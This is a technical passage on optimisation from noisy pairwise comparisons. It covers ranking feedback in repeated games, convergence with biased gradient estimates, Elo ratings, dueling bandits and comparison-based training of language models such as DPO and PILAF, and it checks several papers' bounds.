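Bias does more damage when a researcher adds up many estimates, because even small biases accumulate. Van Opheusden and colleagues, for example, estimate the log probabilities of hundreds of responses and sum them. In three cognitive science tasks, their unbiased method generally recovered the model parameters with less error than fixed-size sampling did with the same average number of draws.

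### Rankings in repeated games

In a repeated game, the utilities may change between answers, so an algorithm may be unable to repeat a question under the same conditions. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and receives only rankings. One of its examples is a platform that recommends food and asks customers to rank the suggestions.

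The rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, in which each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry, so the algorithm can split rankings into pairs. It sets the utility of one reference action to zero. For each other action, it computes the share of the last m rankings in which that action beats the reference. It then estimates the action's utility as τ times the log odds of this share, clipped to [−1, 1].

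This is the plug-in estimate again, but its bias hardly matters here because m was at least 50,000 in the experiments. At m = 50,000 and p = 0.7, the bias would be about 0.00002τ and the standard error about 0.01τ.

The more serious error comes from changing utilities. If each action appears in a round with probability at least q, there are A actions and α is the permitted failure probability, the error is at most

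(τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)²/q)·√(log(4A/α)/m)

plus the total change in utilities over the window. A longer window reduces the first part but increases the second. The first part also grows without limit at both very low and very high temperatures. The factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)² is smallest, at about 13, near τ = 1.4 and reaches 49 million at τ = 0.1. Much of that increase comes from the proof. Since utilities lie between −1 and 1, the slope of the inverse link is at most e^(1/τ) + 2 + e^(−1/τ), and using this slope would reduce the factor at τ = 0.1 to about 2,200.

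If utilities change quickly, no estimator works. Liu and colleagues measure an algorithm by its regret, the utility it loses compared with always playing the best single action. In their counterexample, action b is always worth 0 and τ is 0.1. In the first environment, action a is worth −0.5 in 4 of 13 rounds on average and 0.15 in the others. In the second, a is worth −0.02 in 58% of rounds and 0.1 in the rest. Action a ranks first 57% of the time in both environments, but its average utility is −0.05 in the first and 0.03 in the second. An algorithm that does well in one must therefore keep losing utility in the other. Pooling rounds with different utilities causes the same error as pooling people with different utilities.

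The regret per round shrinks to zero if the total variation of the utilities grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It also does so without this restriction if every ranking covers all actions and reflects their average utility so far, and the temperature stays constant. Liu and colleagues again prove that low regret is impossible when the rankings of these averages are almost noiseless, because the order of two averages does not show how far apart they are.

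When every player in a repeated game uses a suitable version of the algorithm, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed action. In simulated two-player games with ten actions per player, the possible gain from switching fell over ten million rounds at all three temperatures, which ranged from 0.5 to 2. Liu and colleagues also simulated a service that routes prompts to one of four language models, with a reward model supplying the utilities behind the rankings, and average regret fell over time there too.

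## Step sizes and convergence

A constant factor in a gradient estimate changes how fast an algorithm moves, while a bias changes where it stops. One inequality covers both effects. Let f be the loss, which is minus the utility, so that the algorithm now steps downhill: w_new = w_old − η·g. Assume that

- the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance;
- f starts at most D above its minimum;
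- given the current point, E[g] is c∇f plus a bias of length at most b;
- the mean of ‖g‖² is at most G².

### The descent bound

The first assumption limits how far f can rise above its tangent plane, so

f(w_new) ≤ f(w_old) − η∇f·g + (L/2)η²‖g‖².

Averaged over the noise in g, the right-hand side is at most

f(w_old) − ηc‖∇f‖² + ηb‖∇f‖ + (L/2)η²G².

The product b‖∇f‖ never exceeds (c/2)‖∇f‖² + b²/(2c), because the difference between the two is (c‖∇f‖ − b)²/(2c). Substitute this, move the gradient term to the left and add up T steps. The decreases in f sum to at most D, which leaves

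average of E‖∇f‖² ≤ 2D/(ηcT) + LηG²/c + b²/c².

The first term comes from the starting point and vanishes as T grows, and the second comes from noise and vanishes as η shrinks. If b = 0, the best constant step is η = √(2D/(LT))/G, and the bound becomes (2G/c)·√(2DL/T). An analyst who knows G can choose this step size without knowing c. A small c still slows convergence, because the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows as (G/c)². For the symmetric comparisons with d = 10, δ = 0.1 and τ = 1, G = 1 and c is about 0.01, so convergence takes about 10,000 times as many steps as with c = 1. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would not reduce the number of steps, because G would grow along with c.

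The third term remains however long the algorithm runs. It is also the right size, because if the bias is a fixed vector of length b, the expected step is zero wherever c∇f cancels the bias, and the gradient there has length b/c. Avoiding this floor does not require exact proportionality. The derivation with b = 0 uses only E[g]·∇f ≥ c‖∇f‖², so the expected estimate can point partly sideways as long as its component along the gradient is at least c‖∇f‖.

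The literature on inexact gradients makes a similar distinction. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) lists an absolute and a relative error for each of several gradient approximations. Scaling the gradient by a factor c between 0 and 1 gives a relative error of 1 − c, so the error shrinks as the gradient does, whereas a fixed bias is an absolute error. For convex problems, *A Universal Transfer Theorem for Convex Optimization Algorithms Using Inexact First-order Oracles* (2024) reports a result by Devolder and colleagues that inaccuracy in the gradient adds an error of the same order to the loss that gradient descent reaches.

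### Steps that shrink

With a constant step, the noise term LηG²/c never disappears. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed shrinking steps η₁, η₂, … that satisfy two conditions:

Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞.

The first lets the algorithm travel any distance, and the second keeps the total noise finite. Steps of 1/t satisfy both. Repeating the derivation above with b = 0 and weighting each step by its size gives

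weighted average of E‖∇f‖² ≤ (D + (LG²/2)·Σ η_t²)/(c·Σ η_t),

which goes to zero. Replacing η_t by cη_t multiplies the two sums by c and c², so neither condition depends on c.

Some published schedules fail the first condition. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas generated by language models, updates its scores with steps K_max·γ^t, where γ is below 1. These steps have a finite sum, which the paper presents as an advantage in its convergence proof. The finite sum makes the scores settle, but it also limits their total movement to K_max/(1 − γ), so they can settle before reaching the true values, at a point that depends on the starting scores and the first few answers.

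The constant c matters more when the steps are a/t and f is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. The mean squared distance e_t from the optimum then satisfies

e_(t+1) ≤ (1 − 2acμ/t)·e_t + a²G²/t².

If 2acμ is above 1, the bound on e_t eventually falls like a²G²/((2acμ − 1)t). If 2acμ is below 1, the old error fades more slowly than new noise arrives, and the bound falls only like t^(−2acμ). With a = μ = 1 and c = 0.25, this is t^(−1/2). Cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 100 then takes 10,000 times as many steps, instead of 100 times as many at the 1/t rate. For a one-dimensional quadratic loss with these values, 8% of the starting distance remains on average after 10,000 steps and 2.6% after a million.

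The best choice is a = 1/(cμ), which requires knowing c. Setting a to four times this value multiplies the eventual error by 16/7, or about 2.3, while setting it to a quarter of this value makes the error fall more slowly than 1/t. Larger steps are therefore safer when c is uncertain. Steps of a/t^(2/3) avoid the threshold because they shrink slowly enough for old errors to fade at any positive c. The mean squared error then falls like t^(−2/3), and averaging the visited points can restore the 1/t rate.

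### Running averages

The average of signed feature differences can also be updated one comparison at a time:

m_new = m_old + η_t·(y·x − m_old).

With η_t = 1/t, m is exactly the average of the yx values so far and converges to E[yx]. For Gaussian features this limit is c·S·θ*, and no choice of step size removes the factor c.

With a constant η, recent answers count more than old ones, which is useful if the judge's tastes change. However, the estimate never settles. Let s² be the variance of one component of y·x. The variance V of the running estimate eventually satisfies V = (1 − η)²V + η²s², so

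V = s²·η/(2 − η).

With a constant step of 0.01, the estimate is therefore only as accurate as an ordinary average of 199 comparisons, however many answers arrive. In the earlier example with ten Gaussian features, a normal link and a weight vector of length 1, the typical error is then about 40% of the length of E[yx].

### Elo ratings

The rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess is a constant-step algorithm of this kind. After a game between A and B, it changes A's rating by K(w − p) and B's by the opposite amount. Here w is 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and p is A's predicted chance of winning,

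p = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that the update is equivalent to stochastic gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. In this form, θ has one component per player, with one unit equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points, and x is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for everyone else. The update adds η(w − σ(θ·x))·x to θ, with η = K/174.

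*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) compares two different lists of ratings updated with the same games and results. If A's lead over B is larger in one list, A's expected score is also higher there, so A's rating rises less or falls more than in the other list. The paper's contraction lemma shows that the distance between the lists cannot grow if K is small enough. For the chess formula, any K below about 695 is small enough, and the values in ordinary use are far lower. The starting ratings therefore lose their influence, apart from their sum, which every update preserves.

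Elo ratings converge in distribution rather than to fixed numbers, so they keep fluctuating with the same long-run frequencies. Earlier work proved that this stationary distribution is unique, according to *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024), which compares Elo's rate of convergence with that of other Bradley-Terry estimators. Most of those estimators use all the results at once, after the last match.

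According to *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026), the convergence time is inversely proportional to K, while the variance after convergence grows linearly with K. For two evenly matched players who only play each other, a linear approximation near the true gap shows that an initial error shrinks by 63% in about 17 games at K = 20 and about 6 games at K = 60. Afterwards, the rating gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 60 points at K = 20 and slightly more than 100 at K = 60. A 60-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of 59% for the higher-rated player, although the two players are equally good.

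A constant step also biases the ratings slightly, even though the likelihood gradient averages to zero at the true ratings. In the long run, the average predicted score must equal the true win probability. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so an upward fluctuation in the estimated gap raises the prediction by less than an equal downward fluctuation lowers it. The average estimated gap must therefore be larger than the true gap. At K = 20, the estimated gap averages about 205 points when the true gap is 200.

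### The schedule and regret of DBGD

DBGD, the algorithm that moves towards a random neighbour whenever the neighbour wins, has two parameters, the perturbation radius δ and the length γ of each successful step. Since it omits the factor d/δ from the gradient estimate, its effective step size is η = γδ/d. Changing δ therefore changes the step size as well as the bias and the noise.

Yue and Joachims measure the algorithm by its regret. In each round they take the share of users who would prefer the best point to the current point, minus one half, and add the same quantity for the neighbour. Suppose that all points lie within R of the origin and that the win probability changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance. Their Theorem 2 sets

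δ = √(2Rd/(13ℓ))·T^(−1/4) and γ = R/√T,

and bounds the expected total regret by

2λ·T^(3/4)·√(26Rdℓ).

The radius δ balances a noise term proportional to √T/δ against a smoothing and exploration term proportional to δT. The average regret per round falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons. T has to be known in advance.

The factor λ appears because even a concave utility does not give a convex loss. The link flattens for points much worse than the current one, so the chance of losing to the current point is convex only among points that are at least as good. Smoothing mixes in some worse points. If V is the steepest slope of the utility and H is the largest rate at which the link's slope changes, the correction is

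λ = σ′(0)/(σ′(0) − δVH).

It approaches 1 as δ shrinks, but the theorem requires δ to stay below σ′(0)/(VH), which sets a minimum for T.

The constants make the theorem hard to apply. One of the paper's simulations uses the utility −‖w‖² on a 50-dimensional ball of radius 10, with a logistic link, which gives V = 20 and ℓ = 5. The theorem then applies only with at least 830,000 comparisons, and its bound on average regret drops below 1, the largest possible average regret, only after about 85 billion. In the simulation, which Yue and Joachims plot for 100,000 comparisons, average regret was about 0.33 with an exploration radius of about 0.8, six times the theorem's limit.

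Across five simulated utilities, average regret was 6% to 64% higher at the worst radius tested than at the best, although the largest radius was five times the smallest. Giving a similar algorithm the exact win probability instead of one random answer made little difference. With 50 dimensions, the random choice of direction also adds a lot of noise.

Yue and Joachims also simulated a search engine that scores documents by a weighted sum of 367 features. Simulated users compared rankings through a logistic link, with utilities based on NDCG@10, a standard quality measure that gives a perfect ranking a score of 1. Each run had 10 million comparisons, with 100 per update. The table gives the average quality over the run.

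| γ | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 1 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.529 |
| 0.005 | 0.570 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.565 |
| 0.01 | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.573 |
| 0.05 | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.575 |
| 0.1 | 0.557 | 0.566 | 0.568 | 0.571 |

Quality depends more on γ than on δ, but a fairly wide range of both works. At δ = 1, the smallest γ gives an average quality of 0.537 and a final quality of 0.568, so the weights were still improving during much of the run. The largest γ gives 0.568 on average and 0.570 at the end, which is consistent with the noise floor of a large constant step. The best pair of γ and δ gives a final quality of 0.595. A ranking support vector machine with access to relevance information about individual documents scored 0.612.

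The theorem's assumptions don't hold for these results. Small changes in the weights can reorder documents and make the utility jump. The weight vector has length 1, and so does the best perturbation. A smaller perturbation would often leave the ranking unchanged. The users were also simulated with a known link function, so the results can't be used to estimate how much tuning real users would require.

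### A faster rate under stronger assumptions

*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) reduces the regret to order √(T log T). Halving the average regret then takes only slightly more than four times as many comparisons. The cost function must be strongly convex, with bounded first and second derivatives. The link must be three times differentiable, with a positive slope that doesn't increase as the gap grows. The logistic and normal links meet these conditions.

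Kumagai's algorithm also compares the current point with a random neighbour, but it adapts the size and shape of the neighbourhood. Near the edge of the permitted region, it makes perturbations towards the edge smaller so that every neighbour is a valid option. The perturbations also shrink over time, and by the end their radius δ is of order T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, as in DBGD. For a cost function with bounded curvature, however, smoothing changes the value by order δ² instead of δ, so the loss per round from smoothing is of order T^(−1/2) instead of T^(−1/4). Strong convexity pulls the point back towards the optimum and limits how much noise accumulates.

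The theorem gives the leading term as 4d√(CT log T), where C depends on the cost function, the link and the region. Substituting the prescribed step size into the last line of the proof gives 8d instead of 4d, which does not change the rate. The link has a larger effect on the constant. To convert regret in win probability into lost utility, Kumagai divides by the smallest slope of the link over all possible utility gaps, and C can also grow as that slope falls. If the largest gap rises from 2 to 5, the smallest logistic slope falls about 16-fold, and the bound can require up to 4,000 times as many comparisons. That increase is probably far too pessimistic for a long run, because near the optimum the algorithm compares almost equal options, where the link is steepest.

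Kumagai also proves that under normal noise, no algorithm can guarantee an expected utility loss below 0.004·d/√(2T) once T is large enough. Taking two noisy measurements of the cost and recording which is lower simulates a noisy comparison, so an algorithm with T comparisons cannot beat the best algorithm with 2T noisy measurements, for which a lower bound already existed. Reducing each pair of measurements to one bit does not worsen the best achievable loss here, apart from constants, logarithms and the dependence on the shape of the region.

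Whether people's preferences meet these assumptions is another matter. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) calls them very restrictive for preference feedback. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) extends the analysis to biased answers and finds that the regret bound gains the term

2E[Σ b_t·(a_t − a*)],

where b_t is the gradient bias in round t, a_t the current point and a* essentially the optimum. A bias of fixed length can therefore add the same amount of regret in every round. If the biases shrink so that their sum grows more slowly than T, the average regret still goes to zero.

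### When the judge never errs

Noiseless comparisons do not fit the descent bound directly, because the average of y·u is proportional to the normalized gradient. Its length is κ = E|u₁|, or about 0.8/√d, however flat the loss is. If δ is small enough to ignore curvature, the expected decrease per step is at least ηκ‖∇f‖ − Lη²/2, and adding up T steps gives

average of E‖∇f‖ ≤ D/(ηκT) + Lη/(2κ).

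With the best constant step size, reaching an average gradient length of ε takes about πdDL/ε² comparisons in high dimensions. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons. The step size η must shrink or be small from the start, because every update has length η, even next to the optimum.

More careful algorithms search for each gradient direction instead of averaging random ones. For convex problems, *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) gives an explicit limit of

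7d(1 + z²)·log₂(224πd(1 + z)²)

comparisons, where z is the starting distance divided by the target accuracy. For ten dimensions and z = 10, this is about 139,000. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) achieves the accelerated rate that the best methods have with exact function values. At this rate, reducing the permitted loss in utility to a quarter only doubles the number of steps, and the number of comparisons grows almost in proportion. The method also tolerates noise if every answer is correct with at least a known probability above one half. The paper leaves open how many comparisons are necessary when that probability approaches one half for nearly equal options, as it does under the Bradley-Terry model.

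### When close calls are nearly random

Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, study such links without assuming that the analyst knows them. Their target is σ′(0)∇f, which they call the comparison gradient, because the data cannot separate the link's slope from the scale of f. If the comparison gradient has length at most ε, a point a small distance h away in any direction is preferred to the current point with probability at most about 1/2 + εh. An analyst can check this condition from the answers alone, but the bound it implies on the length of ∇f depends on the noise. For a logistic judge, that bound is 4τε.

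Their estimator compares w with w + δu and multiplies the signed direction by d/(2δ). For a smooth f, its bias is of order δ and its variance at most d²/(4δ²) for one comparison. In the descent bound, c is then σ′(0), b is of order δ, and G² is d²/(4δ²). Keeping the bias below ε requires a radius proportional to ε, and the number of comparisons is of order

d²/(δ²ε⁴), or d²/ε⁶.

If the second derivatives also change smoothly, the bias is of order δ², the radius can be proportional to √ε, and the number of comparisons falls to d²/ε⁵. Halving ε then takes 32 times as many comparisons, compared with 64 without this assumption and four with a noiseless judge. Chen and colleagues prove the same two rates for stochastic gradient descent with batches of comparisons. They also prove that estimating the gradient at a single point to accuracy ε takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons, or d²/ε³ if the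 second derivatives change smoothly, even for an estimator that knows the link. These lower bounds would not apply to an algorithm that reaches a flat point without estimating the gradient so accurately.

### Floors from inexact comparisons

Some errors do stop the search early. Suppose that a judge perceives utility gaps only above a threshold ζ and may answer anything below it. The gap between w + δu and w − δu is typically about 2δ‖∇f‖/√d, and curvature can change it by up to Lδ². The answers are informative with certainty only while

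2δ‖∇f‖/√d > ζ + Lδ².

If the radius δ is too small, the utility gap falls below the threshold ζ and goes undetected, but increasing δ too far lets curvature cause steps in the wrong direction. The best compromise, δ = √(ζ/L), guarantees progress only while the gradient is longer than about √(dLζ), which is 0.32 for d = 10, L = 1 and ζ = 0.01. Collecting more answers does not lower this limit, but some utilities, such as quadratic ones, may allow a larger radius and a better result.

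Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, obtain a floor of this form for random noise. The judge sees one noisy evaluation of each point and reports which is lower. The standard deviation of an evaluation is at most σ_f, and that of its gradient at most σ_g. With η = T^(−1/2) and a constant δ, their Theorem 1 bounds the average gradient length by a term of order T^(−1/2) plus a floor of order σ_g + σ_f. But the last inequality in the proof has the floor

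(Lδ + σ_g + 4σ_f/δ)/κ,

where κ is again about 0.8/√d. The theorem drops Lδ/κ, which does not vanish when δ is constant. Even without noise, the stated schedule therefore guarantees only a floor proportional to δ. Shrinking δ like T^(−1/2) and η like 1/T would restore the claimed noiseless rate.

With noise, shrinking δ increases 4σ_f/δ. The best radius leaves a floor of about 5√(dLσ_f) plus the part from σ_g. This resembles the floor for a judge with a threshold because the proof bounds the noise by its absolute size, which allows for errors in the worst direction on every comparison. If the noise is simply added to the utility, independently for each evaluation, it favours neither option and produces an ordinary link. The estimates then remain proportional to the gradient for small δ, and the noise slows the search without stopping it. A floor can be real if the noise also changes the gradient,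 because comparisons may then give some conditions more weight than others.

The simulation tuned a single control parameter at noise levels of 0.01 and 0.05. Over ten trials per method, the errors in the parameter and the cost both fell towards zero. A one-dimensional test cannot show how the number of comparisons grows with d or whether the √d in the floor is realistic.

### Comparisons in real time

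In control problems, a person may have to judge a system before it has settled. *Human-in-the-loop* (Wang, Xu and Jones, 2025) considers a controller that adds a small random change to its inputs at every time step and asks the user whether the new state is better than the previous one. If the user says yes, the controller moves its inputs in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. When the system responds slowly, part of the difference the user perceives may come from earlier inputs, which biases the gradient estimate.

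For a strongly convex loss with constant m, their Theorem 1 shows that the mean squared distance from the optimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − σ′(0)mη per step, down to a floor. The slope σ′(0) corresponds to c. A smaller slope slows convergence and raises the part of the floor due to the step size. Under the theorem, the floor depends on δ and on how slowly the system settles.

The proof has two errors that change the advice on step sizes. Each update has length η/(2δ), so its square is η²/(4δ²), but the proof uses η². The two agree only at δ = 0.5, the radius in the paper's first simulation. The proof also omits the factor 1/d in the average of a random-direction estimate. With both corrections, take a system that settles at once, a logistic link, small utility gaps and a quadratic loss with the same curvature m in every direction. The mean squared distance then levels off near

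ηd/(2δ²m).

Reducing δ alone therefore makes the final error larger. To reduce the error, η has to shrink faster than δ².

In the first simulation, the controller ended up about as accurate as an idealised version in which the system settles instantly, but it overshot more and fluctuated more at the end when the system settled slowly. The second simulation modelled a building with 13 states and an occupant whose discomfort depended on the room temperature. After what Wang, Xu and Jones describe as careful tuning of η and δ, the controller found and held roughly the best temperature over 20 runs. It reached that temperature sooner when the simulated occupant made no mistakes.

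## Training policies and ranking systems from human comparisons

A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights θ. Developers usually train the model on comparisons in two stages. First, judges compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(a) for its quality. They fit it with the logistic loss, using the network in place of a linear utility. Second, they adjust the policy π to raise the average reward of its answers while keeping it close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model they started from.

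What they want to maximise is

J = E[u(a)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where u is the judges' true utility, a is an answer that the policy generates, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Since nobody can observe u, the second stage uses r instead. The first stage therefore determines how good the final policy can be, but its loss measures how well r predicts recorded choices, not how good the resulting policy is.

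### Two gradients that need not agree

DPO, introduced in the section on likelihood gradients, merges the two stages by setting r(a) = β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). The same weights θ then determine both the fitted utility and the policy, so the gradients of the two objectives are directly comparable.

For two answers a and b to one prompt, let t = u(a) − u(b) be the true gap and t̂ = r(a) − r(b) the fitted gap. Let h = ∇r(a) − ∇r(b) be the direction in which the fitted gap widens fastest. The gradient of J is the average of (u(a) − r(a))·∇log π(a). Since ∇log π(a) averages to zero, only differences between answers matter, and

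∇J = (1/(2β))·E[(t − t̂)·h],

where a and b are independent draws from the policy. The uphill gradient of the likelihood is

E[(σ(t) − σ(t̂))·h],

averaged over the pairs that the judges compared.

A step along either ∇J or the likelihood gradient widens a fitted gap that is too small. Each pair's weight in ∇J is the error in its gap, while its weight in the likelihood gradient is the difference between the link's values at the true and fitted gaps, which shrinks at large gaps because the link flattens there. Suppose the policy generates two pairs of answers equally often, one with a fitted gap of 0 and a true gap of 1, and the other with a fitted gap of 4 and a true gap of 5. Both errors are 1, so the pairs have equal weight in ∇J. In the likelihood gradient their weights are 0.231 and 0.011, a ratio of about 20. If the two pairs require different changes to the parameters θ, a likelihood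 step mostly makes the change that the first pair requires.

### Choosing the pairs to compare

The likelihood gradient also depends on which pairs the judges see, and a developer can choose those. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a sampling rule that brings the two gradients into line. If pairs appear with a frequency proportional to

π(a)·π(b)/σ′(t̂),

the average contains the ratio (σ(t) − σ(t̂))/σ′(t̂), which equals t − t̂ up to an error of order (t − t̂)². In the example, the rule shows the judges the second pair about 14 times as often relative to the first, and the weights of the two errors become 0.92 and 0.64.

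Drawing such pairs is easy because the logistic link satisfies 1/σ′(t̂) = 2 + e^t̂ + e^(−t̂). The constant term corresponds to drawing both answers from the policy π. The exponentials correspond to drawing one answer from a policy π⁺, proportional to π·e^r, which favours answers that the current fit rates highly, and the other from a policy π⁻, proportional to π·e^(−r), which favours answers it rates poorly. The pair is drawn from these tilted policies with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), where Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the averages of e^r and e^(−r) under π. Otherwise both answers come from π.

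For a single prompt, the expected likelihood gradient is then

(β/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻))·∇J + remainder.

With several prompts, Feng and colleagues weight each prompt's loss by 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ so that the same constant applies to all of them. Without the remainder, the estimate would be proportional to ∇J. If utilities are at most R in absolute value and gradients ∇r are at most G in length, the remainder is at most 0.1·(1 + e^(2R))·G·E[(t − t̂)²], divided by the same normalising constant. At R = 5, 1 + e^(2R) is about 22,000, so the bound is informative only when the fit is already very good.

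The alignment can be poor at the start of training. If the policy still equals the reference model, every fitted gap is zero and the rule reduces to drawing both answers from the policy. A true gap of 4 then enters the gradient as 1.93 and a gap of 1 as 0.92. This compresses their ratio from 4 to about 2, as happened with the weights of 4 and 1 in the first section.

Feng and colleagues also study the variance of the fit. An answer about a lopsided pair carries little information, and the rule compensates by sampling such pairs more often. Near the optimum, the errors in θ are therefore smallest in the directions to which J is most sensitive. But the theorem doesn't compare the rule with ordinary sampling, which can yield more information per comparison. If half the pairs have a gap of 0 and half a gap of 4, and h is unrelated to the gap, the rule yields only about a quarter as much.

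The practical version, PILAF, uses a fair coin and tilts the policy one token at a time. The stated justification is that Z⁺ and Z⁻ are close to 1 when β is small. In the experiments, however, β was 0.1 and the KL divergence reached about 25, so r averaged about 2.5 and Z⁺ was at least 12. The fair coin can still be a reasonable approximation because only the product Z⁺Z⁻ matters, and this stays near 1 if r varies little among answers to the same prompt.

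The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from an Anthropic data set about helpful and harmless answers. A Skywork reward model, rather than people, chose between the answers. In the iterative setting, the developers collect a large batch of comparisons before each round of training. In the online setting, they collect new ones at every step. The table gives the average reward (higher is better) and the KL divergence from the reference model (lower is better).

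| Sampling | Reward, iterative | KL, iterative | Reward, online | KL, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers from the policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −4.96 | 21.50 |
| Best and worst of eight, by fitted reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −5.54 | 12.35 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −6.42 | 16.46 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −4.88 | 15.42 |

PILAF had the highest J in both settings, −12.30 against −12.80 for the next best method in the first and −6.42 against −6.77 in the second. (The paper reports a J of −8.96 for the third method in the online setting. Given the reward and divergence it reports, this should be −8.07, which doesn't change the ranking.) In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. It also did better than ordinary sampling when both started from a model that had overfitted an older data set.

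Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling and needs no additional judgements. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, and it followed the Bradley-Terry model that the theory assumes. The experiments therefore support the sampling rule for judges of that kind, but they don't test it on people who disagree with each other or whose choices don't follow a logistic link.

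### Policy gradients without a reward model

DPO's formula for r assumes that the policy alone determines the outcome. This is true of text generation, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, but not of a robot that may slip. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) avoids both the formula and the reward model by perturbing the policy's weights, as the algorithms in the section on random perturbations perturb options.

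The policy has d weights, θ, and acts for H steps. A trajectory is the record of its states and actions, and each trajectory has a reward between 0 and H. The policy's value V(θ) is the average reward of its trajectories.

1. Draw a random unit vector v and perturb the weights from θ to θ + δv.
2. Generate N pairs of trajectories, one from each policy.
3. Ask M judges about each pair, and compute the share p̂ that prefers the perturbed policy's trajectory.
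4. Trim p̂ to the range of win probabilities that rewards between 0 and H allow, and apply the inverse link.
5. Average the N estimated gaps, multiply by (d/δ)·v, and take a step in that direction.

The method has to apply the inverse link to each pair's vote share before averaging, because the difference in value between the two policies is the average of the reward gaps. Averaging the N vote shares first would cause the same error as pooling people with different utilities. Because each vote share is inverted separately, the method needs many answers about every pair.

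Even so, the inverted share has the plug-in bias described in the section on inverting the link. Zhang and Ying bound the expected squared length of the value gradient, for a round drawn at random from the T rounds, by a term of order

Hd/T + d²·√(log M/M) + Hd^(3/2)/√N.

The first term comes from the search, the second from the judges' votes, and the third from the randomness of trajectories. The theorem sets δ², up to a constant, to the larger of 1/√M and H/√(dN) to balance errors in the estimated gaps against smoothing.

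Guaranteeing a gradient of typical length ε requires M to grow like d⁴/ε⁴ (ignoring logarithmic factors), N like H²d³/ε⁴ and T like Hd/ε². Halving ε therefore requires 16 times as many judges per pair and 1,024 times as many comparisons in total.

The constants also depend strongly on H. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average error of one estimated gap, with M judges per pair, by K·√(2 log M/M) plus a term that shrinks like 1/M², where K is the steepest slope of the inverse link after trimming. For the logistic link and gaps of up to 10, K is about 22,000, so bringing the bound below 1 would take about 23 billion judges per pair.

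In practice far fewer votes should be enough. The proofs bound the average size of the error, but most of that error is sampling noise, which averages out over the N pairs. The bias shrinks like 1/M for gaps away from the trimming limits. When δ is small, the two trajectories come from nearly the same distribution, so overestimates in favour of one policy almost cancel overestimates in favour of the other. As a result, if the link is symmetric and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with its weights, the factor 1/δ does not magnify the bias as the theorem allows.

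Dai and colleagues extend the method to networks of agents, such as traffic lights that coordinate with neighbouring junctions. The judges for each agent see only H steps of behaviour by agents at most κ links away, and the agent updates its own weights. Ignoring distant agents and later steps adds a gradient bias of at most

BR·((H + 1)γ^H + 2γ^(κ+1))/(1 − γ)²,

where B and R limit the policy's sensitivity to its weights and the reward per step, and γ is the rate at which future rewards lose weight. The bias falls exponentially with κ, but slowly if γ is near 1. At γ = 0.9 and κ = 5, the bound is still larger than the largest possible gradient. The experiments used simulated environments, and the paper counts answers from a trained preference model as human feedback.

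### Keeping only the sign

The inversion step requires a known link. Zhang and Ying's 2026 sequel, *Sign-SZPO*, removes this requirement by estimating only which of the two policies has the higher value. The method draws v from a standard normal distribution and shows each judge two batches of D trajectories, one from each policy. After N comparisons, the weights move along v if the perturbed policy won the majority and along −v otherwise.

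Suppose that the majority is always right and δ is small. Then the update g is sign(v·∇V)·v, and

E[g·∇V] = E|v·∇V| = √(2/π)·‖∇V‖.

The convergence proof needs only this positive correlation, which errors from curvature and wrong majorities reduce. It does not show that the update is unbiased or even proportional to the gradient. Once the gradient is so small that these errors exceed its contribution, the proof no longer guarantees that a step goes uphill on average.

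The theorem assumes that the link is increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero that changes at a limited rate, and that the gradient of V also changes at a limited rate. With the best choice of δ, the expected gradient length is at most of order

√d·(√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0)·N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

up to logarithms. Without the last term, the number of comparisons for an accuracy of ε would grow like 1/ε⁶. This matches the exponent that Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong found for unknown links, and it is better than the 1/ε¹⁰ for the method with a known link.

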